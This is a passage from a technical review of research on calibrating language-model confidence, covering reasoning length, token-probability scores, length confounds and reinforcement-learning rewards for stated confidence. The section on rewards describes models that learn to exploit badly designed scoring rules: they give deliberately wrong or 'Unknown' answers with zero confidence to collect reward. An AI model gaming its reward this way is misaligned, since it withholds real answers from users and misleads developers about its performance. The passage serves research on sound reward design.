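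Two papers report different results. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence and better calibration on tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became harder, models using short reasoning remained highly confident while finding a smaller share of the solutions, whereas models using long reasoning became less confident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports almost no effect. The models' ranges were meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time but did so only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, and more reasoning effort made no significant difference to this when the results for all the reasoning models were pooled.

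### Why two studies seem to disagree

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models and that their calibration improved along the trace. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were overconfident, and increasingly so with greater reasoning effort. The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Mei and colleagues tested no chat models, so their results cannot show whether reasoning models are better or worse calibrated than chat models. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested were also overconfident, rarely stating a confidence below 55 per cent, even though they were better calibrated than the chat models.

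The studies also disagree partly because they scored different sets of answers. Yoon and colleagues scored all answers, while the main evidence for growing overconfidence in o3-mini comes only from questions it always got wrong. When Mei and colleagues averaged over all answers, calibration improved with effort, as Yoon and colleagues found.

Whether extra reasoning improves accuracy explains the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA, but it does not reconcile the two studies. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning models' accuracy on TriviaQA rose by less than one point with each further tenth of the trace, yet their calibration still improved. Podolak and Verma also found that confidence improved on factual questions while accuracy stayed flat, although they measured only how well confidence ranked answers.

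A more promising explanation is that the studies tested different ranges of lengths. Yoon and colleagues cut traces at points between no reasoning and the model's own stopping point. The lowest setting for o3-mini and Claude already included reasoning, so Mei and colleagues measured the effect of further reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models past the natural end of the trace by adding "Wait,", calibration did not reliably improve further. Podolak and Verma also found that most of the gain on factual questions came within the first 200 tokens. Perhaps models raise alternatives and doubts early in their reasoning and mostly repeat them later.

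No study has tested this directly. The models also differ. On the questions they always got wrong, o3-mini's confidence rose more than three times as much as Claude's.

Researchers could settle most of this with one experiment. They would run a model whose reasoning can be switched off, such as Qwen3-32B, on about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA. The model would answer every question at several reasoning lengths, from none to several times its natural stopping point, with the same confidence prompt each time. The researchers would score all the answers, then separately score the questions on which the model gives the same answer at every length, because accuracy on those cannot change. If reasoning merely reinforces whatever answer the model has reached, confidence in this group should rise about as much on wrong answers as on right ones. If the model weighs evidence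 as it reasons, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers should widen, and the length at which it stops widening would show where further reasoning no longer helps.

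## Measurements of token probabilities along the whole trace

Longer reasoning and repeated sampling both require extra computation. The probability of the answer token is a poor substitute because the model mostly copies the answer from its finished trace, which makes the probability too high. But a trace contains hundreds or thousands of other tokens, and the model computes a probability for each one as it writes. Researchers have tried to turn these probabilities into a confidence estimate that needs only one trace.

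### Scores for a whole trace

The simplest score is the average probability of the tokens in the trace. Another is the mean log-probability, the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. Raising e to this mean gives the length-normalised joint probability,

exp((1/T) Σ log pₜ) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T),

where T is the number of tokens. Normalising puts long and short traces on the same scale, so a trace whose tokens all have probability 0.9 scores 0.9 at any length. This geometric mean is more sensitive than the plain average to a single improbable token. If three tokens have probability 1 and a fourth has 0.01, the plain average is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.32.

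A further score measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were at each position, whichever token it then drew. It takes the k most likely next tokens and computes

c = −(1/k) Σ log p(v), summed over those k tokens.

With k = 2, the score c is 2.3 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.7 for two probabilities of 0.5. The peaked distribution scores higher because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. The score fluctuates a lot from token to token, so researchers average it over a window of tokens or over the whole trace.

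A score only has to rank traces if it is used to choose among ten for the same question. Showing a user how likely an answer is to be correct requires a probability that means the same thing on easy and hard questions. Concentration can exceed 1, so it is not a probability without further processing.

### Adding up small differences

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares answer-token scores with whole-trace scores for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and the much harder GSMHard). For the two Qwen3 models, the ECE of the answer tokens almost exactly equalled the error rate, as it does for a model that gives every answer a probability of 1.

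The plain average over the whole trace had a lower ECE than the answer-token scores in all 15 pairs of model and question set. The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the plain average in 11 of the 15. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong answers overlapped at first, because many replies open with similar phrases, then rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that calibrated confidence comes from adding up weak but consistent differences along the trace.

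Their results support the claim that such differences exist more strongly than they support the claim about calibration. The table gives the ECE of the geometric mean for three of the models. The last column gives an estimate of mean confidence, calculated as before by adding ECE to accuracy.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SVAMP | 82.0 | 3.5 | 85.5 |
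| | GSM8K | 77.5 | 9.2 | 86.7 |
| | GSMHard | 25.8 | 59.7 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version built on Llama, 8B | SVAMP | 72.8 | 12.7 | 85.5 |
| | GSM8K | 65.0 | 21.9 | 86.9 |
| | GSMHard | 32.0 | 55.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | SVAMP | 94.3 | 2.5 | 96.8 |
| | GSM8K | 93.8 | 2.8 | 96.6 |
| | GSMHard | 70.1 | 25.6 | 95.7 |

Each model's mean confidence is nearly the same on all three sets, although its accuracy falls by 24 to 56 points from the easiest set to the hardest. The low ECE on the easy sets is therefore largely a coincidence, because the typical probability of a token in a trace is close to the share of easy problems that the model solves.

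Fitting a curve from score to accuracy does not remove this dependence on the question set. Isotonic regression on as few as 50 labelled examples greatly reduced the ECE of the answer-token score on questions from the same set. But a curve fitted to Llama 3.1's answers on GSMHard, where the model was right 35 per cent of the time, raised the model's ECE on GSM8K by 18.9 points. Llama was right 82 per cent of the time on GSM8K, so the curve made its confidence too low. A curve fitted to Qwen3's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 45.8 points.

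Ma and colleagues also reran the model over a fixed trace with random units switched off and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed. This method had the lowest ECE of all the scores on GSMHard for all five models, between 2.8 and 18.8 points. It takes about five extra passes. The researchers tuned the share of units to switch off for each model and dataset, so it is unclear how well the method would do on questions it wasn't tuned for.

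### One model trained in four ways

Training also affects which parts of a trace carry a signal. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared four variants of Qwen2.5-7B, using the concentration score throughout. One was the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and the researchers trained the other three from it on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- The supervised variant learned to reproduce correct traces written by a larger reasoning model.
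- The reinforcement-learned variant used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers only.
- The distilled variant wrote its own traces and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities along them.

The researchers tested confidence at three points. Before reasoning, they used the concentration of the first token's probability distribution to predict whether a vote over many traces would solve the problem. During reasoning, they stopped traces whose confidence over a window of tokens fell below a threshold. After reasoning, they kept the 10 per cent of traces with the highest mean confidence and took a vote among them. The table averages the results over two years of AIME, the AMC 2023 contest and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

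| Variant | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of the full vote (%) | Accuracy of a vote among the top 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

The variant trained with reinforcement learning had the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence afterwards. This is possible because the first test ranks questions against each other, while the second ranks traces of the same question.

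The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets, so the score carried information about difficulty, but with the wrong sign. Li and colleagues interpret the AUROC of 0.320 as a weak ability to judge difficulty, but reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than the distilled variant. Finding out that the ranking needs reversing would require labelled questions, however. And since the score depends only on the first token, it may mostly reflect how the model tends to open its reply to different kinds of problem.

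The rise in average accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because the average gives each test the same weight and an AIME year has only 30 problems. Filtering raised accuracy from 29.3 to 40.7 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of three or four problems, and from 83.2 to 86.7 per cent on MATH500. It made no difference on AMC 2023. The MATH500 gain is the best evidence that the filter works.

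Early stopping worked best for the supervised variant. Cutting its token budget to 30 per cent raised accuracy by 4.6 to 8.5 points on the four sets, because the stopped traces were more often wrong than the others. Its correct traces had higher confidence than its incorrect ones for most of their length. In the reinforcement-learned variant, correct and incorrect traces had nearly the same confidence at first and then diverged. In the distilled variant, incorrect traces became more confident than correct ones towards the end, which explains why filtering finished traces made it perform worse.

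The researchers therefore proposed using confidence only from the reliable part of the trace, which is the last 40 per cent for the reinforcement-learned variant and the first 60 per cent for the distilled one. This raised the reinforcement-learned variant's average to 63.5 per cent when the top 5 per cent of traces voted. They picked these ranges by looking at AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets, but the overlap does not seem to have inflated the method's results, since it did slightly worse than plain filtering on that set. Early stopping is a bigger practical problem, because a token's position as a share of the trace depends on the final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing.

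All of these results come from one trained model per method. The study does not measure calibration in the strict sense, because it tests only rankings and the accuracy of the selected answers.

### How much of the signal is length

If wrong traces tend to be longer, a score that falls with length will rank traces well even if it contains no other information. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested for this effect in DeepConf, a 2025 method that averages the concentration score over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest window average. The test used 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems.

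The main measure was within-problem AUROC, the probability that a correct trace scores higher than an incorrect trace of the same problem. This requires problems with both correct and incorrect traces, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of trace length and ranked the traces by their residuals.

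| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window (DeepConf) | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Simply preferring shorter traces did as well as DeepConf's score or better, and with length removed the score was no better than chance.

Part of the reason is that a longer trace has more windows, so the lowest one tends to be lower. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect, because confidence drifts slowly over long stretches. If token confidences were independent, averaging would shrink the noise about 45-fold and the effect would hardly matter. Mallappa tested this within single traces. As the portion of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. After Mallappa shuffled the same tokens into random order, which removes the drift, it fell by only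 about 0.15.

Choosing traces by DeepConf's score or any other score gave small and inconsistent gains. As a way to save tokens, sampling fewer traces worked at least as well as stopping unpromising ones early. With half the tokens of the full run on MATH500, a vote over fewer traces was right 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for the best stopping rule.

The audit covers one small model on fairly easy problems, and Mallappa notes that DeepConf's published gains come from larger models and harder problems. The audit also does not settle the four-variant comparison, where finished traces were scored by the mean over the whole trace, not the lowest window. But in Mallappa's data the mean also dropped to about chance once length was removed. Li and colleagues' main results include no ranking by length, so some or all of the gain for the reinforcement-learned variant could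 come from preferring short traces. Filtering that variant's traces by length alone would test this.

Length may also explain a finding that token confidence becomes less calibrated as reasoning proceeds. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B solve 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao then split each trace into steps and converted each step's mean log-probability into a confidence between 0 and 1. The ECE of this confidence, measured against the correctness of the final answer, rose from 18.6 points at the first step to 31.2 at the eighth.

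The conversion formula adds 1.5 to the mean log-probability and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A log-probability is never above 0, so the result cannot exceed 0.818. At the first step, all 300 confidences lay between 0.802 and 0.818. Because confidence is almost constant, ECE is the distance between about 0.81 and the accuracy of the traces that reach a given step. The rise to 31.2 points therefore means that only about half of the traces with eight steps were right, compared with 63 per cent of all traces. The eight-step figure is based on either 42 or 25 traces, since two of Zhao's tables disagree.

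The starting accuracy is also in doubt. In a run on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the same model answered about 89 per cent correctly. At that accuracy, a fixed confidence of 0.81 would be too low at the first step, and the ECE curve would look quite different.

Zhao's main method, which doesn't depend on this formula, samples five short completions after each step and computes the entropy of their answers. In the full GSM8K run, 93.2 per cent of traces were right if the entropy never rose from one step to the next, compared with 81.7 per cent of the others. On MATH500 the figures were 63.7 and 30.4 per cent. Longer traces have more chances for a rise, but on the 300 problems the link with correctness remained after Zhao controlled for the number of steps. The total drop in entropy did not predict correctness, partly because a model can converge quickly on a wrong answer. The method uses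 about 1,500 tokens per problem. Checking agreement among three complete traces uses about 830 and was slightly better at picking out reliable answers. Among the 74 per cent of answers rated most reliable by each method, 70.6 per cent were right with agreement among three traces and 68.8 per cent with Zhao's method.

### Counting disagreements between models

*Probability Is Not Enough*, by Li and colleagues (not the Li group behind the four-variant comparison), starts from a method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced all these probabilities with a single constant, calibration generally improved. Much of the method's calibration therefore came from the number of selected tokens, so they looked for a better set of tokens to count.

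Their method runs a second, smaller model over the finished trace and compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. A token counts as divergent if the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions, exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each model family on 100 training problems. With m divergent tokens, the confidence is

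0.95 − 0.09m, but never less than 0.05.

On four sets of mathematics problems and eight models, this method had an average ECE of 13.0 points, compared with 32.7 to 42.4 points for standard scores over the full trace.

The researchers computed these ECE figures on sets balanced so that half the answers were right and half wrong, which is not the mix a user would meet. On such a set, a constant confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, and a score that averages 0.92 has an ECE of about 42, whatever the model's real accuracy. Balancing also changes what a calibrated score means. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time in the balanced set, which is odds of 7 to 3. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1 per cent of MATH500 attempts and 9.1 per cent of AIME 2025 attempts. Multiplying the odds by the real ratio of right to wrong answers on each benchmark shows that a score of 0.7 corresponds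 to an accuracy of about 88 per cent on MATH500 and about 19 per cent on AIME 2025.

The gain was smaller on AUROC, which measures ranking and does not depend on the balance of correct and incorrect answers. The count of divergent tokens had an average AUROC of 0.753, against 0.727 to 0.738 for the full-trace scores, and combining the count with the mean token probability gave 0.808. The method does not divide the count by trace length, so long traces will tend to get low confidence, and the main comparison did not include trace length as a baseline.

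In the version for closed models, which compares two open models, the count was worse than stated confidence at ranking DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, but combining the two worked well. On the balanced AIME 2024 set, raising the stated confidence to the power m + 4 cut ECE from 40.8 to 6.3 points and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.858.

### Checking the claims in the trace

Evidence that token probabilities predict correctness comes mostly from mathematics. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores based on token probabilities on questions that require combining facts or following a short story. With traces from Llama 3.1 8B, no score had an AUROC above 0.60 on any of the four datasets, and most AUROCs were close to 0.5.

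Their own method has two stages. A small network first reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the conclusion is correct. A stronger model then judges whether the context supports each intermediate claim, whether the claim follows from earlier steps and whether it helps the conclusion. A calibrator adjusts the first estimate using these judgements and several other features of the trace.

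The first stage ranked answers slightly better than the best earlier method on all four datasets, with an AUROC of 0.759 against 0.749 on HotpotQA, the set used for training. On HotpotQA, the second stage gave a lower ECE than isotonic regression on the first estimate alone (1.1 against 2.0 points), but on MuSiQue, a harder set, it gave a higher one (2.0 against 1.7).

The Brier score on HotpotQA fell much further, from 0.157 to 0.049, so the judgements separate right from wrong answers far better than the activations do. That may be because inconsistent reasoning is a strong sign of error. But the judging stage also decides whether the final answer is right, and if the judge is given the correct answer when it labels the steps, its labels may reveal to the calibrator whether the final answer is correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrator inherits the judge's noise and bias.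 They also tuned it on validation questions for each dataset, so its low ECE applies to question sets that already have labelled answers.

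## Training experiments on confidence in the answer given

The scores in the previous section extract a confidence from a trace the model wrote for another purpose. Developers can also train the model to state a calibrated confidence after its answer. Most experiments on this try to undo or avoid the effects of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which is the usual way to train a model to reason.

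Yaldiz and colleagues trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, then reinforces attempts with above-average rewards. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and a wrong answer is scored the same whether the model states 99 per cent confidence or 10 per cent.

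### What the mode-collapse argument proves

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Ma group that averaged token probabilities over whole traces) argue that this training inherently leads to certainty. For a fixed question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct traces, so its maximum is 1. They state that without an entropy term, which would reward the model for keeping its probabilities spread out, every optimum puts all the probability on a single correct trace.

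The paper's appendix supports a weaker conclusion. It shows that any distribution over correct traces reaches the same maximum reward, whether it uses one trace or a thousand, so the reward allows collapse but does not require it.

Whether training drifts towards a single trace depends on the update rule. Suppose two correct traces have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong traces share the other 0.5. If each trace has its own score, plain gradient ascent raises the first trace's score four times as fast as the second's, which increases the ratio between their probabilities. A natural-gradient update, which corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities, raises both scores equally and preserves the ratio.

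Collapse also does not harm calibration on the training question itself, because if every trace is correct, the success rate is 1 and complete certainty is calibrated. Ma and colleagues explain certainty about wrong answers by considering unseen questions. They argue that a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on a training question extends to similar inputs, where the right answer may be different. Since text changes by whole tokens, this does not establish how far the certainty extends or whether any real question lies within that range. The proof shows that nothing in the reward discourages certainty, but experiments are needed to determine whether that certainty carries over to unseen questions.

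### Confidence before and after correctness-only training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems. During training, its mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but a product over a thousand tokens would hardly ever reach 0.88, so the reported values are probably per-token averages.

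The gap between confidence and accuracy still narrowed, because accuracy rose from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent. ECE fell from 46.1 to 37.0 points. As evidence of harm, Ma and colleagues cite a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins, which rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. This measure cannot exceed ECE by definition, but many of their published values do, so the rise is hard to interpret. They give clearer evidence in the AUROC of stated confidence, which fell from 0.609 to 0.532 when averaged over five mathematics sets.

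Tests outside the training domain give better evidence because accuracy changes less there. The table shows stated confidence before and after correctness-only training in three studies: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). A different Wang group introduced self-consistency. ECE is in percentage points.

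| Study, model and training domain | Accuracy in domain (%) | ECE in domain | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 53 → 37 | 53.3 → 53.9 | 40 → 46 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1 → 72.9 | 39 → 26 | 47.8 → 52.5 | 45 → 49 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59.3 → 64.2 | 34 → 32 | 45.4 → 43.9 | 47 → 52 |
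| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6 → 66.6 | 42 → 32 | 51.4 → 47.2 | 34 → 48 |

In every row, ECE fell and accuracy rose in the training domain, but ECE increased elsewhere. Lower accuracy explains part of the increase in the last two rows but none of it in the first two. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE equal to its error rate in and out of domain, as if it were certain of every answer. The harm varies between models, however. When Damani and colleagues trained OLMo 2 and Qwen3 on the same questions, ECE in other domains changed by at most one point.

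### A reward for honest confidence

Yaldiz and colleagues' added loss acted on the probability of the answer token. Damani and colleagues instead train the confidence that the model writes. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and each response has four marked parts:

1. The model reasons about the question.
2. It gives its final answer.
3. It analyses what could be wrong with the solution.
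4. It states a confidence between 0 and 1.

If the model states p, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (p − y)².

The reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 0.2, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

Let q be the true probability that the answer is right. By the earlier derivation, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the expected reward is

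q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

If an answer has probability q of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p = q. The expected reward is then q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and extend the result to other proper scoring rules.

A reward based only on the Brier score, with no correctness term, does not favor correct answers, because a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues took a model trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero, and it produced empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

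### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Adding a correctness term does not rescue every proper score. With the log score, a right answer earns 1 + ln p and a wrong one ln(1 − p). An honest model then expects

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The table compares this with RLCR's reward and with a version that doubles the Brier penalty.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Log score |
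|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the log score, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31 if it makes an honest attempt and 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with confidence 0. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds about 65 per cent, or 50 per cent with the doubled Brier penalty.

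A larger bonus for correct answers lowers the log score's threshold but never removes it. At a stated confidence of p, the log penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough to remove the threshold.

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a toy task. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. With the log score, the model almost always answered −1 with confidence 0 and was never right. With RLCR's reward, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 2 points. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score still answered the questions, and its accuracy was only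 2.6 points lower than RLCR's.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same behaviour on practical datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the supporting texts missing. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0 per cent with a correctness-only reward, 9.6 per cent with the doubled Brier penalty and 2.0 per cent with the log score. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the Brier penalty and the log score both drove accuracy almost to zero.

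On the original HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model was right 65.7 per cent of the time, and training with the log score lowered accuracy by only one point. This fits the 65 per cent threshold, but the threshold does not predict the size of the effect everywhere. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, correctness-only training reached 32.3 per cent accuracy, and accuracy with the log score was only about five points lower.

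### RLCR against correctness-only training

For their main test, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Zero, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs were missing from each question, so some could not be answered with certainty. They compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model reads the correctness-trained model's response and predicts whether it is right. The lower rows show separate models trained on mathematics.

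| Method | In domain: accuracy (%), ECE, AUROC | Elsewhere: accuracy (%), ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0, 37, 0.50 | 53.9, 46, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only plus classifier | 63.0, 7, 0.66 | 53.9, 24, 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1, 3, 0.69 | 56.2, 21, 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9, 26, 0.47 | 52.5, 49, 0.52 |
| Mathematics, correctness only plus classifier | 72.9, 10, 0.78 | 52.5, 33, 0.55 |
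| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7, 10, 0.67 | 50.9, 25, 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration in the training domain with almost no loss of accuracy, but its confidences were less impressive at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. Outside the training domain, the model trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

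Training with the reward improved calibration more than writing an analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 3 to 9 points, but made its responses less than half as long.

The RLCR model's confidence responds to the particular attempt. It varied more between separate attempts at one question than between repeated analyses of one solution. If it only forecast the model's success rate on the question, it would be the same for every attempt.

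### Does rewarding calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with it. They attribute this to a conflict between improving calibration and improving accuracy. When a model is overconfident on average and its correct traces tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, lowering its average confidence means writing fewer high-confidence traces, which are also the most likely to be correct. They prove that under these assumptions the direction that improves calibration points partly against the direction that improves accuracy. The size of the conflict is proportional to the covariance between correctness and confidence.

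The proof depends on holding accuracy fixed inside the calibration loss, although training changes accuracy too. An overconfident model can close the gap by becoming more accurate as well as by becoming less confident. If the loss is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, including this second route makes the conflict term

covariance(correctness, confidence) − variance(correctness),

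which is never positive when confidence lies between 0 and 1. The two aims then never conflict.

RLCR's reward formula may also contribute to the lost accuracy. At a stated confidence of p, a right answer receives 2p more reward than a wrong one, whereas in correctness-only training the difference is always 1. A well-calibrated model states low confidence on hard problems, so it has little incentive to get them right. At a confidence of 0.1, the incentive is a fifth as large as in correctness-only training. Standard GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, would partly offset this.

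Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward. The reward for the confidence tokens is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the attempt's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among the group's eight attempts. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one.

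The group share estimates the success rate with much less noise than a single outcome, so it is a natural target for confidence stated before reasoning, which the next section covers. After reasoning, however, the blended target mixes the success rate with the correctness of the particular answer. A model that finds an obvious error in its own trace should state a confidence near 0, but DCPO rewards it most for stating 0.375.

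The absolute difference causes a second distortion. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to calibrated confidence if the score is strictly proper, but the reward they use isn't strictly proper, as Tan and colleagues also point out. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the median of the target, not the mean. If the model can tell from a trace that the answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the target is 0.875 in most cases, so the best response is 0.875.

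DCPO nevertheless did well in its first tests. Averaged over five mathematics sets, it reached 60.8 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 12.8 points, compared with 56.5 per cent and 13.9 points for RLCR. Correctness-only training reached 60.4 per cent accuracy, but only 57.4 per cent when the prompt also asked for a confidence. The second figure is the fairer baseline for RLCR, which puts its accuracy loss on these sets at about one point. The loss was larger on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where accuracy was 26.7 per cent for RLCR, 31.4 per cent for DCPO and 32.0 per cent for correctness-only training.

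Both halves of DCPO's target contributed. Training on the group share alone raised ECE to 20.9 points. Training on single outcomes alone gave an ECE of 13.8 points but lowered accuracy by about two points.

Later tests differ on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a different training algorithm, RLCR was about a point more accurate in that domain than correctness-only training, and DCPO was about half a point more accurate. Lee and Lee found that RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with Qwen3-8B, 2.0 with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The loss seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the training set-up.

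### Confidence that sticks to a few values

Wang and colleagues' main finding, published in September 2026, is that calibration rewards cannot easily change the pattern of stated confidences a model starts with. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5 per cent of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

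Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model samples. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient towards stating a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a trace leads to a right answer 30 per cent of the time, but the model almost always states a confidence of 0.95 and states 0.3 once in a thousand attempts. Stating 0.3 would improve the expected Brier score by about 0.42, but the gradient towards it is 0.001 × 0.42, or about 0.0004.

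This matched what happened when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model continued to state few different confidences per question. Between an easier and a harder mathematics set, accuracy fell by 39.1 per cent while mean confidence fell by only 9.7 per cent. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, by contrast, used the whole range of confidences on HotpotQA. It was trained from a base model, so the clustering of confidences may come from the later training of released models.

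Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with a target like DCPO's, the average of the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60 per cent of the time, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Because 61 per cent of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, the training samples equally from every target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it does not imitate its mistakes.

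| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Mathematics: accuracy (%), ECE, AUROC | Other domains: accuracy (%), ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3, 14.5, 0.824 | 44.0, 31.2, 0.694 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 67.2, 8.6, 0.863 | 45.7, 18.2, 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7, 12.2, 0.782 | 44.0, 32.4, 0.681 |
| DCPO after warm-up | 64.8, 10.4, 0.851 | 44.8, 17.3, 0.728 |

The warm-up also lowered ECE and raised AUROC for the three other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. On AIME 2026, it lowered RLCR's ECE at every token budget, for example from 22.7 to 11.0 points at 10,000 tokens, with about the same accuracy. The researchers drew 32 samples per problem, but the contest has only 30 problems, so a few problems could shift these figures considerably.

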